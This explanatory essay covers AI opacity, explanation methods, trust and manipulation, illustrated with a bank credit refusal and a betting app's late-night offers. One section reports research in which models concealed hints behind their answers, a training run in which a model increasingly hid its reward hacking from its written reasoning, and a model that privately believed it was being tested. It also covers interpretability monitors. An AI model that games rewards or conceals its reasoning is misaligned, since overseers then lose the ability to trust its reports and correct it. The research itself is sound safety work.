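# Explanation, Trust, Accountability and Manipulation in AI Ethics

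## How opacity and manipulation became concerns of AI ethics

AI ethics is the branch of applied ethics concerned with how people ought to build and use artificial intelligence. It is a young field. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (revised 2026), its first conference took place in 2012, and the years from about 2015 to 2020 were an era of "AI Principles". Opacity and manipulation are two of its lasting concerns. A system is opaque when a person cannot find out why it produced its output. Manipulation is, roughly, influence that wrongly steers a person's choice by means other than force or good reasons. Writers on AI ethics ask for explanations to address opacity, chiefly because they expect explanations to earn people's trust and to let people hold someone accountable. They often respond to manipulation by asking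 for disclosure, meaning that people should be told when they are dealing with an AI system or when a company is profiling them.

Two invented cases illustrate what is at stake. A woman applies for a credit card online, and the bank turns her down within seconds because its software estimated that her chance of failing to repay was above the bank's limit. When she calls to ask why, the clerk can see only a score. The engineers who built the software can see everything inside it, but they can't tell her which facts about her led to the refusal either.

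A man bets on football through an app. The company that runs it records every bet, and its software has detected from the records of many thousands of customers that people with his habits tend to bet again if they receive an offer late at night, soon after a loss. At 11.40 one evening, twenty minutes after he has lost, his phone shows a free bet that expires at midnight. He does not think to ask why he received the offer, because nobody has refused him anything.

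The bank and the betting company are both deployers, organisations that use an AI system to make decisions about people or to influence them. Their software may work in much the same way, but the bank wants to predict what a person will do, while the betting company wants to change it.

### How a model becomes opaque

A traditional credit score is a sum that a clerk could do by hand:

score = w₁ × income + w₂ × debts + w₃ × missed payments

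The w's are weights, numbers that set how much each fact counts. In machine learning, a training procedure sets the weights using records of past customers, including whether each one repaid. Starting with arbitrary weights, the procedure computes a score for each customer, compares it with what that customer did, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. "Learning" here means repeating this process over many passes through the records until the weights settle. With three weights, the result is still an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow directly, and the clerk could tell the applicant how many points she lost for missed payments.

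A neural network replaces the one sum with many, each with its own weights. It applies a simple nonlinear function to each result, such as turning negative numbers into zero, and feeds the results into another layer of sums. A small network that takes in 20 facts about an applicant and has two layers of 100 sums has 2,000 + 10,000 + 100 = 12,100 weights. Large language models have billions. No single weight stands for missed payments any more. That fact enters a hundred sums, and its effect on the final score depends on everything else about the applicant, so a missed payment may count heavily against one person and hardly at all against another. The engineers chose the data and the number of layers, but nobody wrote the rule the network applies, and reading all 12,100 weights would not tell them why it refused an applicant.

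The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also uses the credit refusal as its standard example. It uses the term "standard opacity" for this condition, in which the result is opaque even to expert programmers. Some philosophers suspect that a deeper kind of opacity exists that no method could remove, even in principle.

Complexity is only one reason why the applicant gets no answer. The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), separated three:

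- Secrecy. The bank keeps its model from customers and competitors, because it is commercially valuable or because applicants who knew the rule could game it.
- Lack of expertise. If the bank published its code tomorrow, most applicants could not read it.
- Complexity. The model is too large and too tangled for anyone, expert or not, to follow from input to output.

Each source of opacity needs a different remedy. A law that forces the bank to open its files addresses secrecy, but not missing expertise or complexity. Technical education or a competent adviser makes up for missing expertise. Only complexity calls for new technical methods, either a simpler model or a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the fact. An applicant may need all three remedies, but a proposal for "transparency" that does not say which source of opacity it addresses may provide only one.

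The man with the betting app is in a different position, because the company is withholding most of the information he lacks. It may be unable to work out why its model selected 11.40, but it knows that it profiles its customers and for what purpose, and it could tell him both in a sentence.

### Profiles and persuasive systems

Profiling means inferring a person's traits, states or likely behaviour from data about them. It uses the same technique as the credit model. Engineers train a model on people whose trait or behaviour they already know, then apply it to people for whom they have only surrounding data, such as purchases, locations or when they pick up their phones. The output can be a fact the person never told anyone and may not have noticed. Some legal scholars have therefore called for such "derived data" to be protected in its own right.

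A persuasive system selects or writes messages to change what people believe or do. The simplest kind predicts how a person would respond to each of a fixed set of messages, sends the most promising one and records the result to improve its next prediction. When the choice of message depends on a profile of the person or of a small group, this is called microtargeting. A language model can also compose a message for one reader and answer that reader's objections. If the betting company's engineers instruct the system to maximise the number of bets, and people who have just lost money are the easiest to bring back, the system will learn from the data to send them the late-night offers, even if nobody at the company decided to target them.

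Such systems raise concern because they may threaten autonomy, a person's capacity to run their own life by their own choices. Philosophers commonly hold that a choice is a person's own only if the person controls it and knows enough about what they are choosing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, manipulation can undermine either condition, by exploiting impulse, habit and procrastination, which weaken control, or by planting a false belief. The same techniques also have uses that few people would object to. For example, a health service that learns when patients forget their tablets and sends a reminder at that hour is also profiling and persuading them.

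### How explanation became an aim

Explanation was an engineering problem in AI before ethicists took it up. Early AI programs reasoned by applying logical rules to more or less readable symbols, so a program could print the steps it had followed. Engineers built explanations from these printouts. But the programs were expensive to build and failed easily outside narrow settings. Methods that learn from data worked better but produced no readable chain of steps.

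In August 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, offered to fund work on the problem. Its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), gave the aim as enabling users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. According to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, the agency conceived the programme in 2015 and the research ran from 2017 to 2021. Gunning's 2017 progress slides, also titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, list the questions a user should be able to ask a system, including "Why did you do that?", "When can I trust you?" and "How do I correct an error?"

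DARPA wanted users to trust systems "appropriately", which meant learning a system's weaknesses as well as its strengths. An explanation that made people trust a bad system more would have defeated the purpose. The users DARPA had in mind were an intelligence analyst who must decide which of an algorithm's alerts to pursue and a test operator who must decide when to send an autonomous vehicle on a mission. Both work with the system and can overrule it. The woman whom the bank refused is a decision subject, a person about whom someone else's system decides, and she cannot overrule it. An explanation that helps an analyst weed out false alarms will not necessarily help her challenge the bank.

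One of the programme's three suggested strategies was to treat a finished model as a black box and fit a simpler, explainable model to its inputs and outputs. DARPA also raised the possibility of using "story generation" to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. Researchers have worried ever since that an explanation can be convincing without accurately describing what the model did.

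Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, credit the programme with turning explainable AI into a formal research field and making users' trust its central objective. But they argue that the programme also made post-hoc methods mainstream and treated interpretable models as an afterthought, and that researchers now pursue incompatible goals under the name of explainable AI: trust for users, debugging for developers, and accountability for regulators. They cite Hoffman's review of 34 explanation systems published between 2019 and 2021, most of which offered only shallow explanations. Those systems predate current language models, so the review is better evidence about the programme's own years than about systems today.

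Ethicists were concerned with a wider public than DARPA's analysts and operators. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) compared 47 principles from six published sets of AI principles with the four principles of medical ethics (doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy, and justice). The four fitted well, but all six sets also contained some demand to understand AI systems and hold them to account. The paper therefore added a fifth principle, explicability, which combines intelligibility ("how does it work?") and accountability ("who is responsible for the way it works?").

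Floridi and colleagues argue that the other four principles depend on explicability. People cannot ensure that AI does good and avoids harm unless they can tell what it is doing to society. They cannot sensibly choose which decisions to hand over to a system unless they know how it would act in their place. Justice after a bad outcome also requires holding the developers and deployers to account, which requires "some understanding of why this outcome arose". Floridi and colleagues also call explicability "a critical tool to build public trust".

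However, intelligibility and accountability, the two halves of explicability, can exist without each other. A legislature could make a bank pay for every wrongful refusal, whether or not anyone can explain it, and a perfectly intelligible model may belong to a company that no court can reach. The shared name makes it easy to forget that the connection between the two is a claim that needs support.

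Explicability soon entered European policy. In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel appointed by the European Commission that included Floridi, published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The group defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and made explicability one of four ethical principles, alongside respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, and fairness. After a trial period that ended in December 2019, the group turned the guidelines into a checklist that, according to the European Commission, developers and deployers can use to assess their own systems.

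### Manipulation under the heading of autonomy

DARPA's description of its programme does not mention manipulation. This is understandable, because the agency's typical user works for the organisation that runs the system and has little reason to fear that the owner is trying to exploit them.

Floridi and colleagues discuss manipulation in scattered remarks. Their principle of autonomy mostly concerns how much decision-making people delegate to machines and whether they can take it back. In discussing it, they quote a committee of the British House of Lords, which held that nobody should give AI the power to "hurt, destroy or deceive" human beings. Elsewhere they warn that relentless nudging (steering people by the way options are presented) could erode self-determination even when nobody intends it. They say nudging preserves autonomy only when people arrange it for themselves, as when someone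 sets an alarm clock. That is a demanding standard, and the health service's tablet reminders would fail it unless the patients had asked for them. The remedies are much less demanding. For opaque decisions, the same paper recommends clear explanations for individuals, audits, procedures for scrutiny in court, and a way to get redress. For techniques that manipulate attention, it suggests that professional codes of conduct may help.

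The European expert group was more direct, listing manipulation, coercion and deception among the things that AI systems must not do to people. It based this prohibition on respect for human autonomy. A separate part of its guidelines, on transparency, covered the duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine.

The division between manipulation and opacity has lasted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a section on "Human Autonomy & Manipulation" directly before one on "Opacity & Explainability". This ordering dates from 2020 and is described in the entry as having "held up reasonably well". The section on manipulation follows one on privacy, because surveillance supplies the data for profiles used to manipulate people. The section on opacity comes before one on fairness, because bias is hard to detect when nobody can see how a decision was made.

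A newer worry about manipulation is that people cannot trust the digital exchanges they increasingly depend on, because text, voice and video can be faked convincingly. Another is that once a person hands decisions over to an AI agent, no one needs to manipulate the person anymore. On opacity, some scholars now doubt that people need a human decision or a justification at all, and argue instead for a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". A few philosophers combine the two concerns as "epistemic risk", a threat to what people are able to know.

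Four claims carry most of the weight in these debates, and any one of them could be false while the others hold.

1. Explanations earn trust. DARPA built a research programme on this idea and Floridi and colleagues repeat it. It is partly a prediction about how people react, which experiments can check, and partly a claim that the resulting trust is deserved.
2. Explanations support accountability. If the bank must give its reason, the applicant can dispute the reason and a regulator can judge it.
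3. Profiling and persuasive systems manipulate people. This requires an account of manipulation that can apply to software, and evidence that the messages change what people do.
4. Openness protects against manipulation. The European Union's AI Act contains a duty, due to apply from 2 August 2026, to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system. Homo Digitalis (2025), a Greek digital-rights organisation, gives the purpose as reducing deception and fostering trust. If the claim is right, a notice saying that software had picked the moment for his free bet would leave the man with the app better able to ignore it.

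## What counts as an explanation of an AI output

Whether explanations earn trust or support accountability depends on what people actually receive, and the word "explanation" covers very different things. The woman whom the bank refused could get at least six kinds of answer when she asks why. To compare them, suppose the bank used a model small enough to write on one line:

score = 2 × income − 3 × missed payments + years at address

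Income is in tens of thousands of euros, and the bank approves anyone who scores 5 or more. The applicant earns 30,000 euros, has missed two payments and has lived at her address for three years. Her income adds 6 points, her missed payments subtract 6 and her years at the address add 3. Her score is 3, so the bank refuses her.

### Six answers to one refusal

The formula is one explanation, because this model is interpretable. Anyone can check her score with simple arithmetic and work out what the bank would do with any other applicant.

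A feature attribution divides the result among the facts that went into it. It needs a baseline, someone to compare her with. The bank might use its average applicant, who earns 40,000 euros, has 0.5 missed payments and four years at the same address, and scores 8 − 1.5 + 4 = 10.5. Multiplying each difference by its weight gives the attributions:

| Fact | Applicant | Average | Weight | Attribution |
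|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (tens of thousands) | 3 | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 0.5 | −3 | −4.5 |
| Years at address | 3 | 4 | 1 | −1 |

They add up to −7.5, the gap between 10.5 and 3. A neural network has no single weight for missed payments, so attribution methods have to estimate each fact's contribution. The widely used method LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, runs the model on each, and fits a simple sum like the bank's formula to the results. SHAP, also common, adds the facts one at a time, in principle in every possible order, and averages how far each one moves the score. For images, a saliency map highlights the pixels that most influenced the output.

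A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in 2017 that companies give people such statements, partly because a company can produce them without opening up its model. A program searches for an altered applicant x′ who is as close as possible to the real applicant x and who would pass:

minimise distance(x, x′) subject to score(x′) ≥ 5

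With one fewer missed payment she would score 6. With 10,000 euros more income, or two more years at her address, she would score exactly 5. Any of these changes would get her approved. To say which is "closest", someone has to decide how many euros count as equal to one missed payment. The changes also differ in how useful they are to her, since she can stay at her address for two more years but can't go back and make a payment she missed.

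The bank could also show her similar examples. One past applicant had the same income and had lived at his address as long as she had at hers, but he had missed only one payment, and the bank approved him. Another matched her except that he had lived at his address for four years, and the bank refused him with a score of 4. She would have to work out for herself which difference mattered.

If the bank had a language model read her application, she could ask the model to explain the refusal. Its written answer would be a self-explanation. But the model generates that answer the same way it generates any other text, and this process doesn't guarantee an accurate account of what led to the refusal.

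Finally, an explanation can describe a model's internal mechanisms. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out what the parts of a network compute, and check their ideas by altering a part and watching what happens to the output. For the bank's one-line model, the mechanism and the formula are the same thing.

The attributions and the three counterfactuals are all true, and the bank chooses which to give her and which baseline to use. Suppose it compared her with its typical *refused* applicant, who earns 20,000 euros, has one missed payment and one year at the address, and scores 2. Her income would now count for +2, her missed payments for −3 and her years at the address for +2. Her income would count in her favour instead of against her, although neither she nor the model has changed. A deployer can also use this freedom to steer her.

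More than one of these answers counts as a real explanation. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, define explanations as answers to why-questions and defend pluralism about them, drawing on the view in philosophy of science that a good answer depends on what the questioner wants to know. The attributions in the table answer the question "Why did I score 3 when the average person scores 10.5?", and the counterfactuals answer "What would have got me to 5?" An applicant who wants to try again needs the counterfactuals, while a regulator who suspects that the bank penalises people for moving house needs the weights.

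### Explaining a decision and justifying it

None of these answers shows that the bank was right to refuse her. An explanation gives the causes of an output, and a justification gives reasons for thinking the output correct. The weight of −3 on missed payments helps to explain her score. To justify the score, the bank would need evidence that people who have missed payments default more often, and by enough to warrant deducting three points per missed payment. It would also have to defend counting years at an address, since that counts against people who rent on short leases. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, criticizes attribution methods in general because they show which inputs influenced a prediction but not whether the prediction fits what experts know or respects any explicit standard.

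Afroogh and colleagues make the same distinction when they say that explainable AI, by default, explains "the model, not the world". Their example is a credit model that uses an applicant's age only to correct its other inputs, by subtracting the part of each that varies with age. An attribution method will rate age as important. This is true of the model, but a reader will naturally infer that people of some ages are worse at repaying, which may be false.

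A correct output can also come with bad reasons. Afroogh and colleagues cite a study of news verification in which 25% of the explanations written by GPT-4, now an old model, gave incorrect rationales for correct labels. Similarly, a person may say they chose a seat for the light when they really chose it because of which hand they use. With language models, a record of what the model did is especially easy to confuse with an argument that it was right, because one fluent paragraph can pass for both.

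### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did, regardless of how convincing it sounds. The formula is perfectly faithful to the one-line model because it is the model, but a post-hoc explanation can describe the model incorrectly.

Suppose the bank's real model deducts three points per missed payment for people who earn under 35,000 euros and none for anyone else. A method that fits one simple sum to all the bank's customers, half of whom earn less than that, will put the deduction at about 1.5 points per missed payment, which is wrong for every customer. LIME reduces the problem by fitting its sum only to cases near the applicant, but then the answer depends on which cases count as near, and those near an applicant who earns 34,000 euros fall on both sides of the 35,000-euro threshold. According to Afroogh and colleagues, such approximations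 tend to be least accurate close to the boundary between approval and refusal, where the decision is least obvious and people most want it explained. They also report that different methods can give conflicting explanations of the same output. In one criminal-justice case, an explanation suggested that a model depended on a person's race when it more likely depended on age, which was correlated with race in the data.

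Checking whether an explanation is faithful is difficult because usually nobody knows the right answer, which Schuster and Boge call the ground-truth problem. They propose two consistency tests instead: a method should first give consistent explanations for relevantly similar cases, and then several different methods should agree. Failing either test is good evidence that something is wrong, but passing both is weaker evidence that the explanation is faithful because, as they acknowledge, all the methods may agree and still be mistaken.

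Asking experts whether an explanation looks right does not test whether it accurately describes the model's reasoning. Afroogh and colleagues describe a study of a language model that assigned scanning protocols in neuroradiology. An attribution method highlighted certain words in the requests, and removing those words made the model perform much worse. Experts who reviewed the highlights found that the highlights often missed the clinically decisive concepts and included generic or spurious terms. Afroogh and colleagues conclude that the highlights misrepresented the model's reasoning, but the evidence is at least as consistent with the highlights being accurate and the model relying on the wrong words.

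### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people making high-stakes decisions should stop explaining black-box models and use interpretable ones instead. A post-hoc explanation must be wrong in some cases, because a perfectly faithful one would equal the original model and make it unnecessary. If a method's explanations are right for 90% of applicants, the other 10% receive wrong ones presented with the same confidence, and readers can't tell which are wrong.

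The usual reply is that complex models are more accurate, so a bank that gives them up will refuse more good customers and lend to more bad ones. Rudin argues that simple models often do about as well when the data consist of a modest number of meaningful facts, such as income or past offences, and have been prepared carefully. Her best-known example is a set of three if-then rules, based on age, sex and number of past offences, that predicted re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts.

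The reply is much stronger for images and language. A single pixel or word means little by itself, and no short formula over pixels or words comes close to what large networks can do. Leonelli accepts Rudin's criticism of post-hoc methods but points out that "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." (A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions.) He proposes that when someone claims a benefit, a language model would process the documents and suggest values for a few named variables, such as employment status and residency. A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by explicit probabilities, would then calculate the conclusion. The claimant could challenge a particular variable or link. However, an opaque model would still translate the documents into variables, and Leonelli describes that interface as the most uncertain part of the design.

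Credit scoring belongs with Rudin's examples. The inputs are few and each has a plain meaning, so a bank that prefers a network with 12,100 weights ought to be able to show how much accuracy the extra weights add.

### Must an explanation either overwhelm or mislead?

Afroogh and colleagues go further than Rudin and argue that the aim of explaining complex models to their users is paradoxical, because an explanation can't be both truthful and useful to them. A deep explanation follows the model's actual computation but is too complicated for users to understand. A superficial one, such as a bar chart of important features, is easy to read but leaves out or misstates what the model does, and gives users a false sense that they understand it.

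Schuster and Boge describe the same tension as a matter of degree. They borrow a formula from Anders Søgaard, in which the best explanation minimises a weighted sum. With λ as the weight, it can be written like this:

discrepancy between explanation and model + λ × size of explanation

If λ is zero, there is no penalty for size, and the best explanation is a full copy of the model. As λ grows, the explanation gets shorter and cruder. Different readers need different values of λ. An engineer who has weeks to look for a fault needs a lower value than someone deciding whether to accept a single prediction.

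The dilemma is therefore weakest for specialists. Afroogh and colleagues themselves report that explanation tools have helped developers with debugging, and they exempt models that are interpretable to begin with from the dilemma. Auditors fall somewhere in between. They can hire experts and run the model on cases they choose, and they seldom need to understand all of it. For example, an auditor can submit two applications that differ only in address to find out whether the bank's model treats them differently.

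The decision subject is the hard case, since she has neither the time nor the training for a deep explanation. But the argument conflates two faults of short explanations. Afroogh and colleagues write that simplification reduces "completeness or faithfulness", yet an incomplete explanation can still be faithful if it claims little. "With 10,000 euros more income you would have been approved" is a very incomplete description of the bank's model, and it is also true. The bank could confirm it by rerunning the model with only the income changed, even if the model were a network that no engineer understood.

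Part of the dilemma remains, because people read more into a true statement than it contains. The applicant may conclude that income was the main problem, when she lost more than twice as many points for missed payments. She may also assume that the offer will still stand next year, after the bank has retrained its model. Counterfactuals are also harder to apply when the input is a letter or a photograph, because it is unclear what counts as a small change. So the argument of Afroogh and colleagues succeeds against a readable summary that claims to show how a complex model works, but not against short answers to narrow questions.

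### What language models write about their own reasoning

Language models seem to offer explanations that are both readable and faithful. They can describe their reasoning in ordinary words at whatever length the reader likes, and reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. The chain of thought is a faithful explanation if its steps are the ones that led to the answer.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's chain of thought reveals what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers inferred that the hint had influenced it and checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. It did so in about 25% of such cases for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and in 39% for DeepSeek-R1,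 a Chinese reasoning model.

These percentages depend heavily on how the researchers set up the test. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the test and found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint 74.8% of the time. The paper gives three likely reasons for the difference: its hints were more explicit, the model may have been updated, and its automated judge accepted more kinds of statement as an acknowledgement. Even on this more generous count, about one in four influenced answers did not mention the hint. Training a model to reason in writing appears to help. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention the cues they use significantly more often than models without such training.

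Further training can also make the written reasoning less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's safety report. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%.

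This was one small run outside any production model, and the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end. But in a similar run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Any company that trained a model to give explanations its customers or regulators liked would face the same danger.

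### Reading the model from the inside

Researchers who doubt a model's own account can examine its activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works. For years Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to understand networks completely by breaking them into components and describing how these interact, but this proved difficult. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had reported a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

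One reason Lindsey gives is that written reasoning may be becoming a poorer guide. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Tools that translate activations into text have made more progress. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One copy turns activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Both receive a higher reward when the rebuilt activations are closer to the originals. When Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it revealed cases in which the model believed it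 was being tested and did not say so. The researchers supported these findings with independent methods. This was necessary because the training does not directly reward faithfulness, so a description could let the second copy rebuild the activations accurately and still mislead a human reader.

Simpler tools can also be useful. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) picked out individual neurons, the smallest units of a network, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

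Lindsey's team judges that tools that turn activations into text are good enough to form the basis of monitors Anthropic runs in production, but not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The tools also require access to the model's internals. A bank that rents a language model from another company may not have that access, and its customers don't.

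## Whether trust in AI requires explanation

People have to decide whether to trust systems they can't look inside, and policy writing often assumes that they need an explanation first. The OECD's *What explainable AI is, why it matters* says that "trust is built on understanding" and that users who grasp a system's logic are more likely to follow its recommendations. But following a recommendation is only desirable if the recommendation is good. The philosopher Onora O'Neill made the same point about trust in general in a 2013 talk, arguing that it is foolish to aim for more trust because people ought to trust the trustworthy and not the untrustworthy. The proper aim is well-placed trust, and an explanation that leads a doctor to stop trusting a bad model serves that aim as well as one that leads her to trust a good model.

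### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude towards a person or thing, and trustworthiness is a quality of that person or thing. Either can exist without the other. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) gives the example of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without a medical qualification. Her patients trusted her, but she was not trustworthy. Conversely, prejudice leads people to distrust others who are honest and competent.

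Reliance involves less than trust, since it is only acting on the expectation that something will perform. In her 1986 essay "Trust and Antitrust", Annette Baier distinguished the two by asking how people may properly react to a failure. In her example, Kant's neighbours could tell the time by his regular habits. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. A friend who repeats a secret does betray the person who confided it. Baier thought this was because the neighbours counted only on Kant's habits, whereas someone who trusts a friend counts on the friend's good will.

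Many philosophers conclude from this test that nobody can properly trust a machine. In *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025), Hatherley argues that AI systems have no good will towards patients and no motive to act in their interests, so a doctor can rely on these systems but not trust them.

Kelp and Simion disagree in *Trustworthy AI* (2024). They borrow a case from the philosopher Katherine Hawley, in which a man brings extra sandwiches to work every day. His colleagues may come to rely on the sandwiches, but they can't reasonably feel betrayed on the day he brings none, because he owed them nothing. Kelp and Simion infer that betrayal depends on a broken obligation, and argue that AI systems' functions give them something like obligations. Just as a heart ought to pump blood, a diagnostic system ought to diagnose. On this account, a system is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed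 to do its job as its makers designed it to.

Two critics of Kelp and Simion pointed out that, on their account, if the function of YouTube's recommender system is to keep people watching, it could be perfectly trustworthy while promoting conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion accept that it would be trustworthy at keeping people watching. By the same reasoning, the software behind the late-night betting offers is trustworthy at producing bets, but that doesn't reassure the man who receives the offers. Users usually want to know whether a system will serve their own purposes, and it can fulfill its deployer's purposes without doing so.

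Much of this dispute is about the word "trust". Hardly anyone denies that it can be reasonable to act on a machine's output without checking it every time. Whether or not we call that attitude trust, we can ask whether it requires explanation.

### Whom people trust when they trust AI

Good will is easier to find in a person or an organisation than in an AI system. Margit Sutrop argues that talk of trust in AI is really about trust in the people and institutions that develop, deploy and use it. *Trust in medical artificial intelligence* (Nickel, 2022) also gives the system a role. A doctor gives it "discretionary authority", a limited power to settle certain questions, and expects it to work as it should. But the developers owe the doctor a working system, so the doctor trusts them through it. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson adds a practical reason to focus on the companies rather than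 the software: companies that call their products trustworthy may later blame the products for harm that the companies caused.

Durán and Pozzi object that developers can't always foresee what a learning system will do, so trust in the system can't simply be trust in its developers. This objection is weak because nobody can foresee every effect of a new medicine either, but patients can still trust a manufacturer to test it, report bad results and withdraw it if necessary.

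The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen argues in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that scientists must trust colleagues whose work they can't check, and that such trust is possible only between agents who can be held to account. Scientists now depend on opaque AI applications in the same way, but these applications are not agents. Peters (2024) replies in *Living with Uncertainty* that developers can bear responsibility for what their opaque systems do, and that purely human science also involves some uncertainty, since any inference from limited evidence can be wrong.

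von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, recommends making the whole social and technical setting of AI worthy of trust. That needs more than good components. Kelp and Simion point out that a network of people and machines can treat some groups unjustly even if every person in it means well and every machine is reliable.

Which explanation would help depends on whom or what a person trusts. A patient who trusts her hospital to choose its software carefully has little use for a map of the pixels that most influenced the software's output. She would learn more from how the hospital tested the software and how it handles errors. Her trust does not replace accountability, which concerns whether the hospital must answer for those errors.

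### The argument for explanation

The claim that trust requires explanation can be set out as an argument with two premises:

1. Trust is warranted only if it rests on good reasons.
2. Without an explanation of an output, nobody has good reasons to trust that output.
3. Therefore, warranted trust in an output requires an explanation of it.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Few people would reject the demand for good reasons, but it is unclear who must have them. An airline passenger usually knows nothing about the engines and trusts that inspectors do. If trust required first-hand reasons, hardly anyone's trust in complicated technology would be warranted. The premise is plausible only if people can rely on reasons that others have, provided those others are competent and honest. An explanation that only engineers understood might then be enough to warrant everyone else's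 trust.

Reasons for trusting a tool must also bear on whether it works. People often stop questioning a tool because constant questioning would make it useless. That may be a sensible practical reason, but it is not evidence that the tool works.

Most of the dispute is about whether good reasons to trust an output can come from anything other than an explanation.

### Reasons from testing

Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, argues that people can trust AI without explanation, by separating kinds of trust. Some kinds involve a belief about motives. For example, a woman who leaves her cat with a neighbour may trust him to look after it out of good will, or because he takes his promise seriously. This trust is reasonable only if she understands why he acts as he does, so Baron grants that explanation is plausibly necessary for it. But current AI systems have no good will and make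 no moral commitments, so trusting them in this way would be a mistake even with an explanation.

More modest kinds of trust suit machines better, such as relying on a system without continually questioning it, or Nickel's discretionary authority. Baron thinks that evidence of good performance is enough for these. In a radio interview, Philosopher's Zone's *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), he imagines an alien device, found in a field, that recommends recipes. Nobody on Earth can explain it, but its owner tries it many times and always likes the food, so it seems reasonable to keep using it. A hospital can likewise compare a system's diagnoses with what patients turn out to have, and measure how often they are correct and for which patients. Baron accepts that an explanation would make reliance easier, but denies that it is necessary.

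Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, had already defended a similar view of medical AI, called computational reliabilism. It holds that people are justified in believing a system's results if a reliable process produces them. According to *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, the evidence of reliability comes from four sources:

- verification and validation, which check that the program works as intended and that its results match reality
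- robustness analysis, which tests whether the results hold up when inputs or assumptions change
- the history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- expert knowledge

Durán and Pozzi use the drug baricitinib to illustrate how such evidence builds up. A system built by the company BenevolentAI identified the drug as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that it might increase herpes infections in certain patients, and the company's team then advised caution with those patients. The system's suggestion became more credible because scientists debated and tested it, which they could do without examining the model's inner workings.

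Computational reliabilism also has gaps. Durán and Pozzi define a reliable algorithm as one that gives scientifically valuable outputs "more often than not", a standard that a system with 60% accuracy would meet. They admit that a generally reliable system may still miss one patient's cancer, and that testers who have only a few kinds of evidence will give those too much weight. So a hospital can use the theory to choose what kinds of evidence to collect, but it must still decide how much evidence is enough, given the harm an error would do.

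Alex London compared black-box medical AI to medicines in a 2019 article. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without fully understanding its effect. Their reasons for prescribing both drugs came from trials and experience. London argues that insisting on explainable systems when they are less accurate could harm patients.

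Medicine also shows that a good explanation can mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave certain drugs to heart attack patients to suppress irregular heartbeats, which were known to precede sudden death. When researchers compared two of the drugs with a placebo, more than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on the placebo.

Anyone who relies on post-hoc explanations also seems to need testing, because of what Durán and Pozzi call a "transparency regress". Suppose a hospital uses a second program to explain its diagnostic model. The second program may be biased or miss something important, so the hospital needs a reason to trust it too. A third program could explain the second, but then the hospital would need a reason to trust the third. At some point the hospital has to accept a method because it has performed well in tests. If test results can justify trust in the explaining program,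 they should also justify trust in the diagnostic model. The regress does not arise for an interpretable model, whose workings a person can check directly.

### When a track record is not enough

Ning Fan's *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness* (2025) replies to Baron. According to Robertson's *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025), Fan holds that opaque AI systems are not proper objects of trust, while Baron holds that people can trust them given "a sound inductive basis". Robertson sides with Baron and considers his case stronger than Fan allows.

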